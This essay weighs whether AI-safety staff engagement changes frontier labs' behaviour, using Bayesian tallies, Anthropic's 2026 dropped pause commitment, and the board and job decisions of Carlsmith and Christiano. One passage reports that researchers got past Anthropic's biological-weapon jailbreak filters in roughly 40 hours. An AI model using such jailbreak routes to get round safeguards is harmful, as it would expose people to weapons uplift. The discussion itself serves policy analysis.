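| 6 kept out of 10, with the weight of only 3 episodes | 1.39 | 85% | 26% |

Four kept commitments out of ten should hardly change anyone's mind, because we should expect a similar number whether or not engagement matters. The average would be five if it does and three or four if it doesn't. But ten out of ten would be about 35 times as likely if engagement matters as if it doesn't, which would raise the doubter's probability that it matters from 20 percent to about 90.

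The first two rows treat the ten commitments as independent, but the labs' decisions tend to be correlated. One chief executive may decide the fate of several promises at once, labs copy each other, and a change of government affects all of them in the same month. A common approximation is that n episodes count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between them. A correlation of 0.26 reduces ten episodes to three. The ratio of 2.98 then shrinks to 2.98^(3/10), or 1.39, as in the last row. The same correction applies to a list of ten broken promises from one company in one year.

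The most disputed number is the baseline of 0.35, the share of commitments that labs would have kept without engagement. Nobody can calculate it from the log, and every way of estimating it depends on assumptions that could be wrong. The next table shows how the result for the six kept commitments changes when only the baseline changes.

| Commitments the labs would have kept anyway | Likelihood ratio | Believer | Doubter |
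|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 99% | 90% |
| 35% | 2.98 | 92% | 43% |
| 45% | 1.29 | 84% | 24% |
| 50% | 1 | 80% | 20% |

Two people can therefore agree about every episode and calculate correctly, yet one can end up almost certain while the other learns nothing. A person who gives equal weight to baselines of 20, 35 and 50 percent should use a ratio of about 2.2. Collecting more episodes won't help these people agree unless the new ones provide evidence about the baseline.

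### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause is a good test case because both sides cite it and several people had said in advance what they expected. The company replaced its responsible scaling policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, compares the old and new terms.

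| | Until February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or release if safeguards fall behind the models | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards already in place against chemical and biological weapons | A requirement | Still a requirement, whatever competitors do |
| Security that could stop a state from stealing the model | A requirement at a later threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
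| Plans for later safeguards | Required levels, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of goals that don't bind the company |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

The two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They apply to a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if the race is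 close and some competitor is careless, which is roughly the situation it describes when explaining the change.

The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admitted that this had not happened yet. In its announcement, Anthropic added that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clear, but they had moved slowly.

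Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea and later joined Anthropic, led the rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and considers it an improvement. He argues that a promise to pause gave the company a strong reason not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced it to stop. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but he writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. His testimony is useful to both sides, because it supports his case for dropping the promise but also suggests that commercial pressure can influence a company's risk assessments even when safety staff write them.

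Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it couldn't control. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the promise when they decided whether to work at Anthropic or support it, and that breaking it will make later agreements between labs harder. But he also thinks it was more honest to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly later. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

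### What each camp had expected

Reformists had at least two expectations. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero. Hubinger had also told a critic that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. He now says he was describing where the lines were and did not claim they would never move. He adds that the plan always depended on governments turning such policies into law, and that people should now have less faith in it.

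Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's 2023 proposal partly supports him, because it let a developer continue if its rivals were rushing ahead. But in the comments on his post, critics quoted an earlier piece where he wrote that developers would delay a model "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. Others replied that he had also suggested escape clauses in that piece. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

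Abolitionists and other critics mostly expected the promise to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky had called the policy empty. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not secure their models against states, and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it, which it did. Williams and Freund, who are not abolitionists, had also thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why the change worried them less than it worried others.

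Suppose that, if engagement doesn't matter, Anthropic had an 80 percent chance of dropping such a promise within 29 months. How far the outcome should move a reformist then depends on the kind of engagement they believed in.

| What the reformist believed | Chance of the promise being dropped if they were right | Likelihood ratio | Believer at 80% moves to | Doubter at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
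| Safety staff can hold a lab to a costly promise | 30% | 0.38 | 60% | 9% |
| Safety staff can improve a lab's safeguards but can't make it pause alone | 70% | 0.88 | 78% | 18% |

On these figures, the episode is strong evidence against the first belief and almost none against the second. A reformist may have held the second belief all along, but should be able to point to something they wrote before February 2026 that shows it. People remember their own forecasts as better than they were, including critics who say they saw it coming. The prediction market is better evidence than anyone's memory because its forecasts are dated.

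Some evidence also supports the second belief. Karnofsky says the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (to trick into giving forbidden help) on questions about biological and chemical weapons. By his account, researchers worked on filters for this largely because the policy required them, and it took many departments to install the filters, handle customers' complaints and decide who should be exempt. Only an insider could give this kind of detail about how a decision happened, but he is judging work he advised on. He is less sure that this work was the best use of everyone's time, and he calls the policy's effect on security mixed.

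Habryka doubted that the filters would stop a serious attacker, and guessed that anyone could get past them with about ten hours of work. One of his examples involved a chemical weapon that the filters weren't meant to cover. A researcher whose team had got past the biological filters replied that this had taken more like 40 hours, and that Anthropic had since fixed the flaw. So the policy probably did change the company's behaviour, but its effect on risk is still in dispute.

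One policy thus produced both a kept promise and a broken one. Someone tallying episodes could count it as one success, one failure, or one of each, and the two outcomes are far from independent.

### When every outcome confirms the theory

If a kept promise would raise your confidence that engagement works, a broken one has to lower it. Yudkowsky named this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay, and it follows directly from probability theory. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. Then

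P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E).

Your present confidence is the average of the two levels it might move to, weighted by how likely each is, so they can't both be higher than it is now. Using the earlier figures, the believer, who is 80 percent confident, gives the lab a 47 percent chance of keeping a single promise. The believer's confidence should rise to 85 percent if the lab keeps the promise and fall to 75 percent if the lab breaks it. Weighted 47 to 53, these average 80 percent.

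The rule allows one outcome to matter much more than the other. If you are nearly certain that a lab will keep its word, seeing it do so should barely change your view, but a breach should change it a lot.

Anthropic's own account of its policy comes close to breaking the rule. It credits the strict version with making Anthropic build stronger safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks, then presents the removal of the strictest promise as a further improvement. A reformist who took the promise in 2023 as a sign that safety staff had influence, and its removal in 2026 as a sign of their good judgement, has counted both outcomes in favour of engagement. Karnofsky is less open to this objection, because he had wanted the promise gone for a year and so, by his standards, its survival during that time was bad news.

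The Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic, which the leaders of PauseAI signed, has the same weakness on the opposing side. If safety branding mainly helps Anthropic attract investors and staff, keeping a promise does harm because it strengthens the brand. But the Center also complains that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The two complaints are consistent if the company made the promise for show and abandoned it once it became inconvenient. Still, anyone who makes both should be able to say how Anthropic could have handled the promise to its credit.

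Yudkowsky asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and not to count a new promise or an early hopeful sign against it. He is right that making a promise is not the same as keeping it. But because a lab can break a promise to pause on any day and never finishes keeping it, a list compiled under his rule would slowly fill with broken promises even if most labs were behaving well. The remedy is to set a date for checking each promise, and to record it as "kept so far" if the lab has done what it said.

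### Why the same evidence can push people apart

The best-known experiment on mixed evidence suggests that people handle it badly. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the psychologists had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The psychologists varied which design produced which result, so that neither result always came from the better method.

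Students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it all read one study on each side. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted, whichever design it used. At the end, supporters said they now favoured the death penalty more, and opponents said they now opposed it more.

Lord and his colleagues thought it was acceptable to look harder at a surprising result. A physicist who reads that something has travelled faster than light should suspect the equipment. The mistake, they argued, was to use a belief to discount a contrary study and then treat the remaining evidence as new support for that belief. An abolitionist makes this mistake by dismissing a lab's safeguard as public relations because labs can't be trusted, and then counting it as another reason not to trust them. A reformist can make the same mistake when dismissing a resignation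 letter.

Later researchers confirmed the first half of the finding more often than the second. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people often said mixed evidence had made their views more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after didn't show this change. The 1979 experiment had relied on students' own reports of change. In 1996, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that becoming more extreme was only one of several common responses.

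In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three large experiments, one of them based on the death penalty materials. They assigned the evidence at random so they could compare people who had read it with similar people who hadn't. They found no sign that contrary evidence backfired. People on both sides tended to move a little toward the position supported by what they had read. This is encouraging for the dispute over engagement, although most people in these experiments didn't have careers that depended on the answer.

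People whose views move further apart after seeing the same evidence may still be reasoning correctly. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that two people who agree on how likely the evidence is in every possible situation can still draw opposite conclusions from it if they disagree about some further fact. They claimed only that the 1979 results couldn't rule out that the students had been rational.

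Anthropic's dropped promise fits their argument well. The further fact is whether the promise was useful or was distorting the company's judgement. Suppose two readers agree on these chances that Anthropic would drop it:

| | The promise was doing harm | The promise was useful |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff have influence | 60% | 20% |
| Safety staff have little influence | 30% | 50% |

Influential staff would remove harmful rules and defend useful ones. If staff have little influence, management is more likely to drop the useful rules, because those are the ones that might stop it from training a model.

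The first reader is 80 percent sure that safety staff have influence and 90 percent sure that the promise was doing harm. For this reader, the removal has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, which raises confidence in the staff's influence to 88 percent. The second reader gives the staff a 20 percent chance of having influence and is 90 percent sure that the promise was useful. For this reader, the same removal has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers confidence to 11 percent. Although neither reader has made a mistake, the gap between them has grown from 60 points to 76.

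Both readers should still be consistent, however. If Anthropic had kept the promise, the first reader should have fallen to 72 percent and the second should have risen to 27 percent. A reformist who would have celebrated Anthropic keeping the promise can't use the first reader's reasoning to defend dropping it. The example also suggests that the two should next argue about whether the old promise was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Internal drafts of those assessments from 2025 would be much better evidence on that than another broken promise at another company.

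### The past record and the next promise

The record is direct evidence about whether engagement worked between 2023 and 2026, but it helps predict whether engagement will work in 2027 only if the labs' situation stays similar.

The labs' incentives have already changed a good deal. In February 2026, an Anthropic executive argued, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky wrote the same month that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. After that summer's incidents, Altman said that the Hugging Face breach was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that the pace of development might have to slow to give society time to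 adapt. By September, Fortune was describing two leading labs that seemed to be competing to be more attentive to safety, as long as neither slowed down enough to lose its customers.

In November Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else. Karnofsky's forecast may still be technically correct, since Amodei attributed the delay to a new and higher standard rather than to the old kind of policy. But few people in either camp would have predicted the delay in February. An event that both sides considered equally unlikely has a likelihood ratio near 1, so the delay is better evidence of how quickly the labs' circumstances can change than of who was right about engagement.

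The promises are also getting harder to keep. Anthropic says it met its present standard at reasonable cost, but that one company may be unable to reach the next levels of security alone. Yudkowsky's version of the abolitionist case is specifically about promises that require a real sacrifice. He can't recall an AI company that kept one when the time came, except that Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind to get an ethics board from Google. If he is right, a record made up mostly of easy promises will make labs look more reliable than they will be when it matters. Anyone keeping a tally should at least separate the easy promises from the hard ones.

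The law makes some kept promises less informative. Suppose that, because of California's SB 53, a lab without safety staff would keep a promise to follow its safety framework 80 percent of the time, and a lab with safety staff would do so 85 percent of the time. One kept promise then has a ratio of 1.06, compared with 1.43 in the first example.

A simple way to allow for all this is to estimate how likely the next few years are to work like the last few. After six kept commitments out of ten, the believer was at 92 percent and the doubter at 43. Suppose both see a 60 percent chance that the old pattern will continue, and a 50 percent chance that engagement will matter if it doesn't. The believer should then put the overall chance that engagement will matter in future at 75 percent, and the doubter at 46. The more they think the world has changed, the closer their forecasts should be, even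 if they still disagree about the past.

### Predictions to register now

Few people in this dispute have said publicly what would change their minds. Mowshowitz is an exception. In April 2026 he wrote that Anthropic was not going to let its commitments stop it, but promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. Such a pledge is hard to apply without numbers, as the November delay shows. Amodei considers six weeks a long time, and Lifland thinks the steps in Amodei's essay didn't go far enough.

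Either camp could put probabilities on the following events now, and check them at the end of 2027.

| Event by 31 December 2027 | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
| A frontier lab delays a leading model by three months or more for safety reasons, without an incident or a government order | Reformists |
| Anthropic meets most of its roadmap goals and weakens none because it couldn't reach them | Reformists |
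| Another frontier lab publishes a risk report that covers its unreleased models and lets outsiders review it, though no law requires this | Reformists |
| OpenAI or Google DeepMind removes the conditions for halting development from its framework | Abolitionists |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, and goes ahead without publishing a strong argument that the risk is contained | Abolitionists |

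The third and fourth rows test what people said about version 3.0 when it came out. Karnofsky hoped that other companies would copy the reports and feel pressure to make theirs good. Williams and Freund worried that others would copy only the weaker commitments.

A prediction is useful only if the two sides give it different probabilities. If both put the fourth event at 70 percent, neither should change its view when it happens. Suppose a reformist gives the three-month delay a 40 percent chance and an abolitionist gives it 10. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the doubter at 20 percent should move to 50. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.67, and the believer at 80 percent should drop to 73, a change the reformist has to be willing to make for the forecast to count as a prediction.

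All five events are about what labs do, and a lab might act for reasons other than engagement, such as delaying a model for three months because its insurers insisted. Each side would therefore also have to write down why it expects each event. A prediction about what happens when engagement stops tests more directly whether engagement was the cause. For example, people who think Balesni was essential to the planned commitment on keeping models monitorable should now give OpenAI a lower chance of signing such a commitment by the end of 2027 than they would have given before it dismissed him, while people who think someone else would have done the job should give the same chance as before.

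## Whether to judge engagement without asking what would have happened otherwise

Every method described so far depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Some critics think we should stop relying on such claims. Richard Ngo makes the fullest case for this in *What just happened?*, his history of how alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities.

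### Ngo's case against marginal reasoning

Ngo objects to marginal reasoning, in which people justify a decision by the difference it would make if everyone else carried on as before. He argues that the future could go many ways, and the past could have too, so someone who wants a job at a lab can nearly always find a scenario in which taking it helps.

Ngo adds that people often do want to find one. Important projects tend to come with money, prestige and closeness to power, and he admits that these were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. A researcher who spends an hour imagining how a project might help, and five minutes imagining how it might do harm, will sincerely believe that it helps even if it doesn't.

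Marginal reasoning also treats other people's decisions as fixed when they are linked to one's own. Ngo compares it to the reasoning of an investor who believes the market is a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Other investors have the same plan, and each of them makes the bubble bigger by buying. Ngo suspects that the team behind ChatGPT told themselves someone else would release such a product if they didn't, though he doesn't remember how they justified it. The people most likely to do so were safety-minded researchers at other labs, who could make the same argument about OpenAI.

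Ngo thinks the safety community was too charitable, and too afraid of powerful people, to point out bad reasoning in public. He wants the community to assume by default that people are rationalising when they appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate. He would make an exception for people who have shown a lot of integrity, such as those whom others would trust to blow the whistle on their employer.

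The premise about the number of stories is hard to deny, since changing only the assumed baseline turned the same six kept commitments from strong evidence for engagement into no evidence. The premise about motives has weaker support, because Ngo knows his own motives much better than other people's. A commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, had praised one of OpenAI's early papers on human feedback. Ngo then moved slightly towards the view that the work was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

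Ngo's proposed norm, that a counterfactual counts only when a person of integrity puts it forward, would also lead people to argue about one another's characters instead of the evidence. Another participant agreed with Ngo that rationalisation is common but saw no great alternative, and preferred a community that earnestly tries to think through consequences over one whose rules exclude too many useful strategies. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team wanted an argument that avoided assessing the past impact of alignment work, but couldn't find one.

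### "Others would have done it anyway"

Holden Karnofsky met a similar objection in 2023, when he published a plan for reducing AI risk that included a careful lab at the frontier. A commenter doubted the claim that others would do a bad thing anyway, because it requires too much certainty about what they would do and leaves out indirect effects, such as one more strong company showing investors that competition is possible. The commenter thought almost no other company was at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months.

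Karnofsky agreed that there was some effect but thought it small in a field with many players. He also thought it a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI forward by as many months. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he had worried more about acceleration, but he thought the extra harm had fallen since. His marriage to Anthropic's president gave him a personal reason to find the harm small, but his point about products is sound.

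The commenter distrusted counterfactuals at first but later offered one, measured in months. This was unavoidable, because denying that the others would have done it anyway is also a claim about what they would have done.

Such claims can at least draw on facts about the industry. Borretti's *On Inevitability* argues that a race with only two countries and a few companies is hardly inevitable. By comparison, Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons. With so few participants, it is less likely that another will always step in, and each company's decision matters more to its rivals.

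### Three labs with the same excuse

Suppose three labs are racing to build dangerous AI. Each year of delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because researchers would use the time to prepare. Each lab also lowers the risk by 1 point while it stays in the race, because its safeguards protect people from some of the dangers. The date when dangerous AI arrives depends on how many labs are racing.

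| Labs racing | Years until dangerous AI | Years gained if one more lab stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0 | 11 | – |

A lab that stops alone gains the world 0.2 years, worth 0.4 points, and gives up safeguards worth 1 point. Each lab can therefore say truthfully that, given what the other two are doing, its presence makes the world 0.6 points safer. But if all three stopped, the world would gain six years, worth 12 points, and lose safeguards worth 3. Together the labs make the world 9 points more dangerous. The three separate delays add up to only 0.6 of the six years, so marginal reasoning leaves most of the race without anyone to blame. (Shapley values would assign two years to each lab.)

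Formal theories of responsibility can have the same problem. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024), an agent has a "weak excuse" for a bad outcome if the others could have acted in a way that made the agent's choice better than the alternative. All three labs have this excuse, because each does better by racing if the other two race. If stopping was the only alternative, none of them is inexcusably responsible under the paper's definition.

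A similar excuse appears in at least one lab's published rules. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's safety framework about whether the remaining risk from a release is acceptable. One consideration is that the release probably adds little risk if other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If two labs with weak safeguards both reason this way, each can justify releasing its model by citing the other's.

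But we know that the three labs jointly cause the race only by asking what would happen if they all stopped, which is another counterfactual. Each lab goes wrong by asking only what would happen if it stopped, and by assuming that its rivals wouldn't react. If one lab stopped first, the second would make the world 0.6 points safer by following it, and the third would then make it 9 points safer. A lab that expected its rivals to care about these gains would have a good reason to go first.

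That reason disappears if one of the three will race whatever the others do. By stopping, the other two then gain only one year, worth 2 points, and lose safeguards also worth 2 points. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have set up independent tests and promised to stop together once a model reached a set threshold. But by July 2024 Meta was only one point behind Anthropic on an index of model capabilities, and a year later xAI had matched OpenAI's o3 model. Such a pledge would have had to include Meta and xAI or allow for what they might do.

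### Integrity

One alternative is to judge people by their integrity. Ngo looks for people who criticise the powerful when few others will, give up money or influence for their principles, and admit their mistakes. He doesn't count donations to charity as good evidence, since generous people can also be dishonest.

Checking whether someone kept a stated principle requires only a record of what they said and did. Measuring a sacrifice does require a counterfactual, because a sacrifice is the gap between what someone has and what they could have had. That counterfactual is usually manageable to estimate, since a rejected job offer, for example, comes with a salary. Judgements of integrity can still rest on factual mistakes. Ngo first cited Amodei's publication of the scaling laws paper as a failure to hold back dangerous work, then withdrew the charge after seeing more evidence.

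Integrity is most useful for deciding whom to trust, which is Ngo's main concern, but we can't judge from it whether engagement changed a lab. A scrupulous researcher can spend five years at a lab and change nothing, and a lab can adopt a safeguard because a researcher who wanted a promotion pushed for it.

### Complicity

Another approach is to ask whether people take part in something wrong, whatever difference they make to it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who doesn't share his objections and will pursue the research with more zeal.

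Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, would have to say that George should obviously take the job. He objected that this ignores the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, and treats George's deepest commitments as just one more thing to weigh. Williams assumes the colleague is right about the other chemist. His argument differs from Ngo's because he thinks that even a counterfactual we are sure of may not settle what to do.

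Geoffrey Irving helped start DeepMind's work on language models and later left to join the UK AI Security Institute. *What just happened?* quotes him as writing that safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. When he left, he thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the harm were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

George's case fits some lab jobs better than others. He would be working on the weapons himself, like an engineer who joins a lab to make its models more capable, hoping to do it more slowly than the next applicant would. The case fits a researcher who looks for dangerous flaws less well, because that researcher is trying to prevent the harm. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team compared safety work to the work of a wartime medic, and also to that of an engineer who makes weapons more precise to spare civilians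 but also makes the army more effective. Ngo thought the weapons engineer was the closer match.

To choose between them, we have to know how much the safety work helps the lab build dangerous systems, which is a question about causation. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern, 2018) reports general agreement that moral responsibility involves causation, blameworthiness and intention. The causation need not be but-for causation. Under the NESS test, each of the three racing labs can count as a cause, because each belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the race. But the same test would also count many suppliers and customers, and it doesn't identify who contributed most. We can tell people to avoid complicity without estimating their effect, but we usually need an estimate to tell them how complicit a particular job would make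 them.

### A rule everyone could follow

Ngo also advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others. His practical reasons include that other people may copy you and that you help set the norms of your field. He also thinks it is worse to underestimate your influence than to overestimate it. Other reasons come from decision theory and from Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to adopt. Ngo expects that people who followed this advice would be much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, or to justify racing by saying they are the good guys.

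The advice works well for the three labs, since each would have to ask what happens if all three race. For individual jobs, the answer depends on how the rule is worded. "Nobody who fears AI should work at a frontier lab" sounds like a way to deprive the labs of talent, but one of Ngo's readers concluded that if everyone followed it, only people who didn't fear AI would be left to build it. The reader thought the rule should instead be that people who fear AI take part. Another participant noticed that the reader had used Ngo's own test to reach the opposite conclusion.

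To choose between the two rules, we have to ask what the industry would do without any worried staff. That is a larger counterfactual than the one Ngo wanted to avoid, which was what a lab would do without one researcher. People can defend some rules, such as not deceiving the public, without forecasting what an industry would do. Those rules forbid certain conduct at a lab but don't settle whether to work there.

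Christiano once proposed a version for questions of personal integrity, in which you imagine that choosing an option makes everyone know you are the kind of person who chooses it. Ngo replies that this misses the most damaging case, where you never criticise your employer and people trust it partly because they assume you would speak up. If everyone knew you never criticised it, your silence would mislead nobody.

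### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith relied on several of these approaches when he explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without the company. A frontier lab can set good standards for testing, publish alignment research, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. But he distrusts any argument that relies on the company doing them even when that would cripple its business. He also notes that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

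He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He accepts that a person who joins an institution will, by default, strengthen whatever it is doing. An employee of a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm, unless their own work counteracts it. He believes some people's work does, and that it can be morally permissible as well as useful.

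Carlsmith also responds to the argument that Anthropic should act on the policy it wants every lab to follow. He writes that some competitors appear willing to push forward whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't lead them to hold back. This matches the version of the three-lab example in which one lab never stops. He still thinks the only acceptable reason to build superintelligence now is that someone else may do it anyway, and he supports enforceable agreements that would remove that reason.

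His clearest condition for leaving is being unable to do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, which he will treat as a strong reason to go. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about other subjects as long as he speaks only for himself. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes he will admit it and leave, but he thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

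One reader thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight. Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his shares lose value, but he recognised that the shares might still affect his judgement. A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, when his job might require him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

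### Christiano's reasons for joining OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano's appointment to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit became public in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join its safety and security committee, which has authority over the company's safety practices. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

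In a personal statement, Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He wrote that labs can do a lot on their own, including slowing down, but he thought an acceptable level of risk would require national and international coordination. His appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and he asked the world to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

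His argument is about what OpenAI could achieve. He doesn't estimate what the committee would do without him or compare the seat with his other work. He remains a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had worked on evaluating frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that he will now withdraw from all model evaluations there and from anything that involves OpenAI. A full account of his effect would have to subtract whatever the government loses. He also doesn't name any event in his statement that would make him resign.

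Another former OpenAI researcher made the sharpest criticism of Christiano's decision to join the board, arguing that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity. The critic thought that by joining, Christiano was committing himself not to speak frankly about AI companies, and left Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety work, because his outlook was so influential there. Someone replied that a few thoughtful people might reasonably give up their public voice to reason with powerful institutions, while others stay independent. A third person asked why everyone accepted that people had to choose between speaking publicly and engaging with these institutions.

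Christiano acknowledged softening his tone because he was now a director. Some readers took this as a bad sign, while one found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Both could be right, since the growing danger may have made his writing starker overall even though being a director softened it.

A different critic thought it unethical to do any technical work for OpenAI but found a board seat defensible, because they trusted Christiano to resign and say why if things went wrong. Another reader asked about his departure from OpenAI in 2021, when staff who left were signing agreements not to criticise the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and never addressed it publicly. The critic counted this as evidence against his willingness to speak out, but found his long explanation fairly reasonable. Christiano also said he owns no shares in OpenAI,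 so the objection that Carlsmith faced does not apply to him.

Other readers doubted that the committee could do much with its power to halt a release, because most of the danger may come from training and internal use of models, and the company might ignore its own rules. One reader asked what would get done with Christiano present that would not have been done before. This is the but-for question again, and it is a fair one to ask anyone who takes such a seat.

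### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Ngo has a more moderate proposal that both camps could adopt. He thinks people who make complicated decisions should say publicly which beliefs those decisions depend on, admit it if events disprove one of them, and announce it if they come to rely on different beliefs. He prefers individuals to do this for themselves, because when a group signs a statement, nobody in particular has to answer for it.

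Anthropic's early restraint shows why it helps to have a dated statement of what would justify a change of course. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, staff and outsiders could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. Carlsmith sees some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed not to push it, but he distinguishes breaking a promise from changing one's mind after sincere reluctance. Without a dated statement, it is hard to tell which happened.

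A condition of this kind commits a person to do something, which a forecast about the labs does not. Someone joining a lab's safety committee might publish the following conditions for resigning.

| I will resign if | Can outsiders check it? | Does it need a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab drops its published promise to let outsiders test new models | Yes | No |
| The lab releases a model after the committee votes to stop it | Only if someone discloses the vote | No |
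| The lab stops me from publishing my criticism | Only if I or someone else reveals it | No |
| After two years, I can't identify an important decision that I changed | Hardly | Yes |

The conditions that avoid counterfactuals are easier to apply, but only the last condition tests whether the person is making a difference. A committee member could go ten years without breaching any of the other conditions, even if the lab would have behaved the same way without that member.

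Simple conditions are also harder to evade. One writer advised worried employees to stay at their labs and refuse harmful work until the company fired them. A critic answered that resignations are public, but outsiders can't easily check a private refusal, and the employee can easily rationalise doing less than they planned. Outsiders can partly check Carlsmith's condition about his writing, because they can see what he publishes, but only he knows what he would have liked to publish. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and a reader reasonably asked under what conditions.

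A public condition creates pressure not to recognise when it has been met. Karnofsky described how Anthropic's promise to pause gave the company an incentive not to conclude that a model was dangerous. An employee who has promised to resign if the lab crosses a line will likewise be reluctant to see that it has, especially with a large salary or shares at stake. Management might also learn how far it can go before anyone leaves. Someone outside the company should therefore help to judge whether the condition has been met, and the employee should be free to leave for other reasons.

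Confidentiality limits what even a good condition can achieve. Suppose Christiano had written in September that he would resign if OpenAI dismissed safety staff for talking to outside evaluators. Within a month, Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI had dismissed him for this, and OpenAI denied it. Outsiders couldn't have told whether the condition had been met. But they could have asked Christiano a precise question that he, as a director, was in a position to investigate, and his answer would have been evidence about both him and OpenAI.

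The requirement that engagement made a difference is worth keeping, even though it is hard to test. An independent person could write down a forecast of what would happen without the engagement before the newcomer's first meeting, as in the proposed log of requests to labs.
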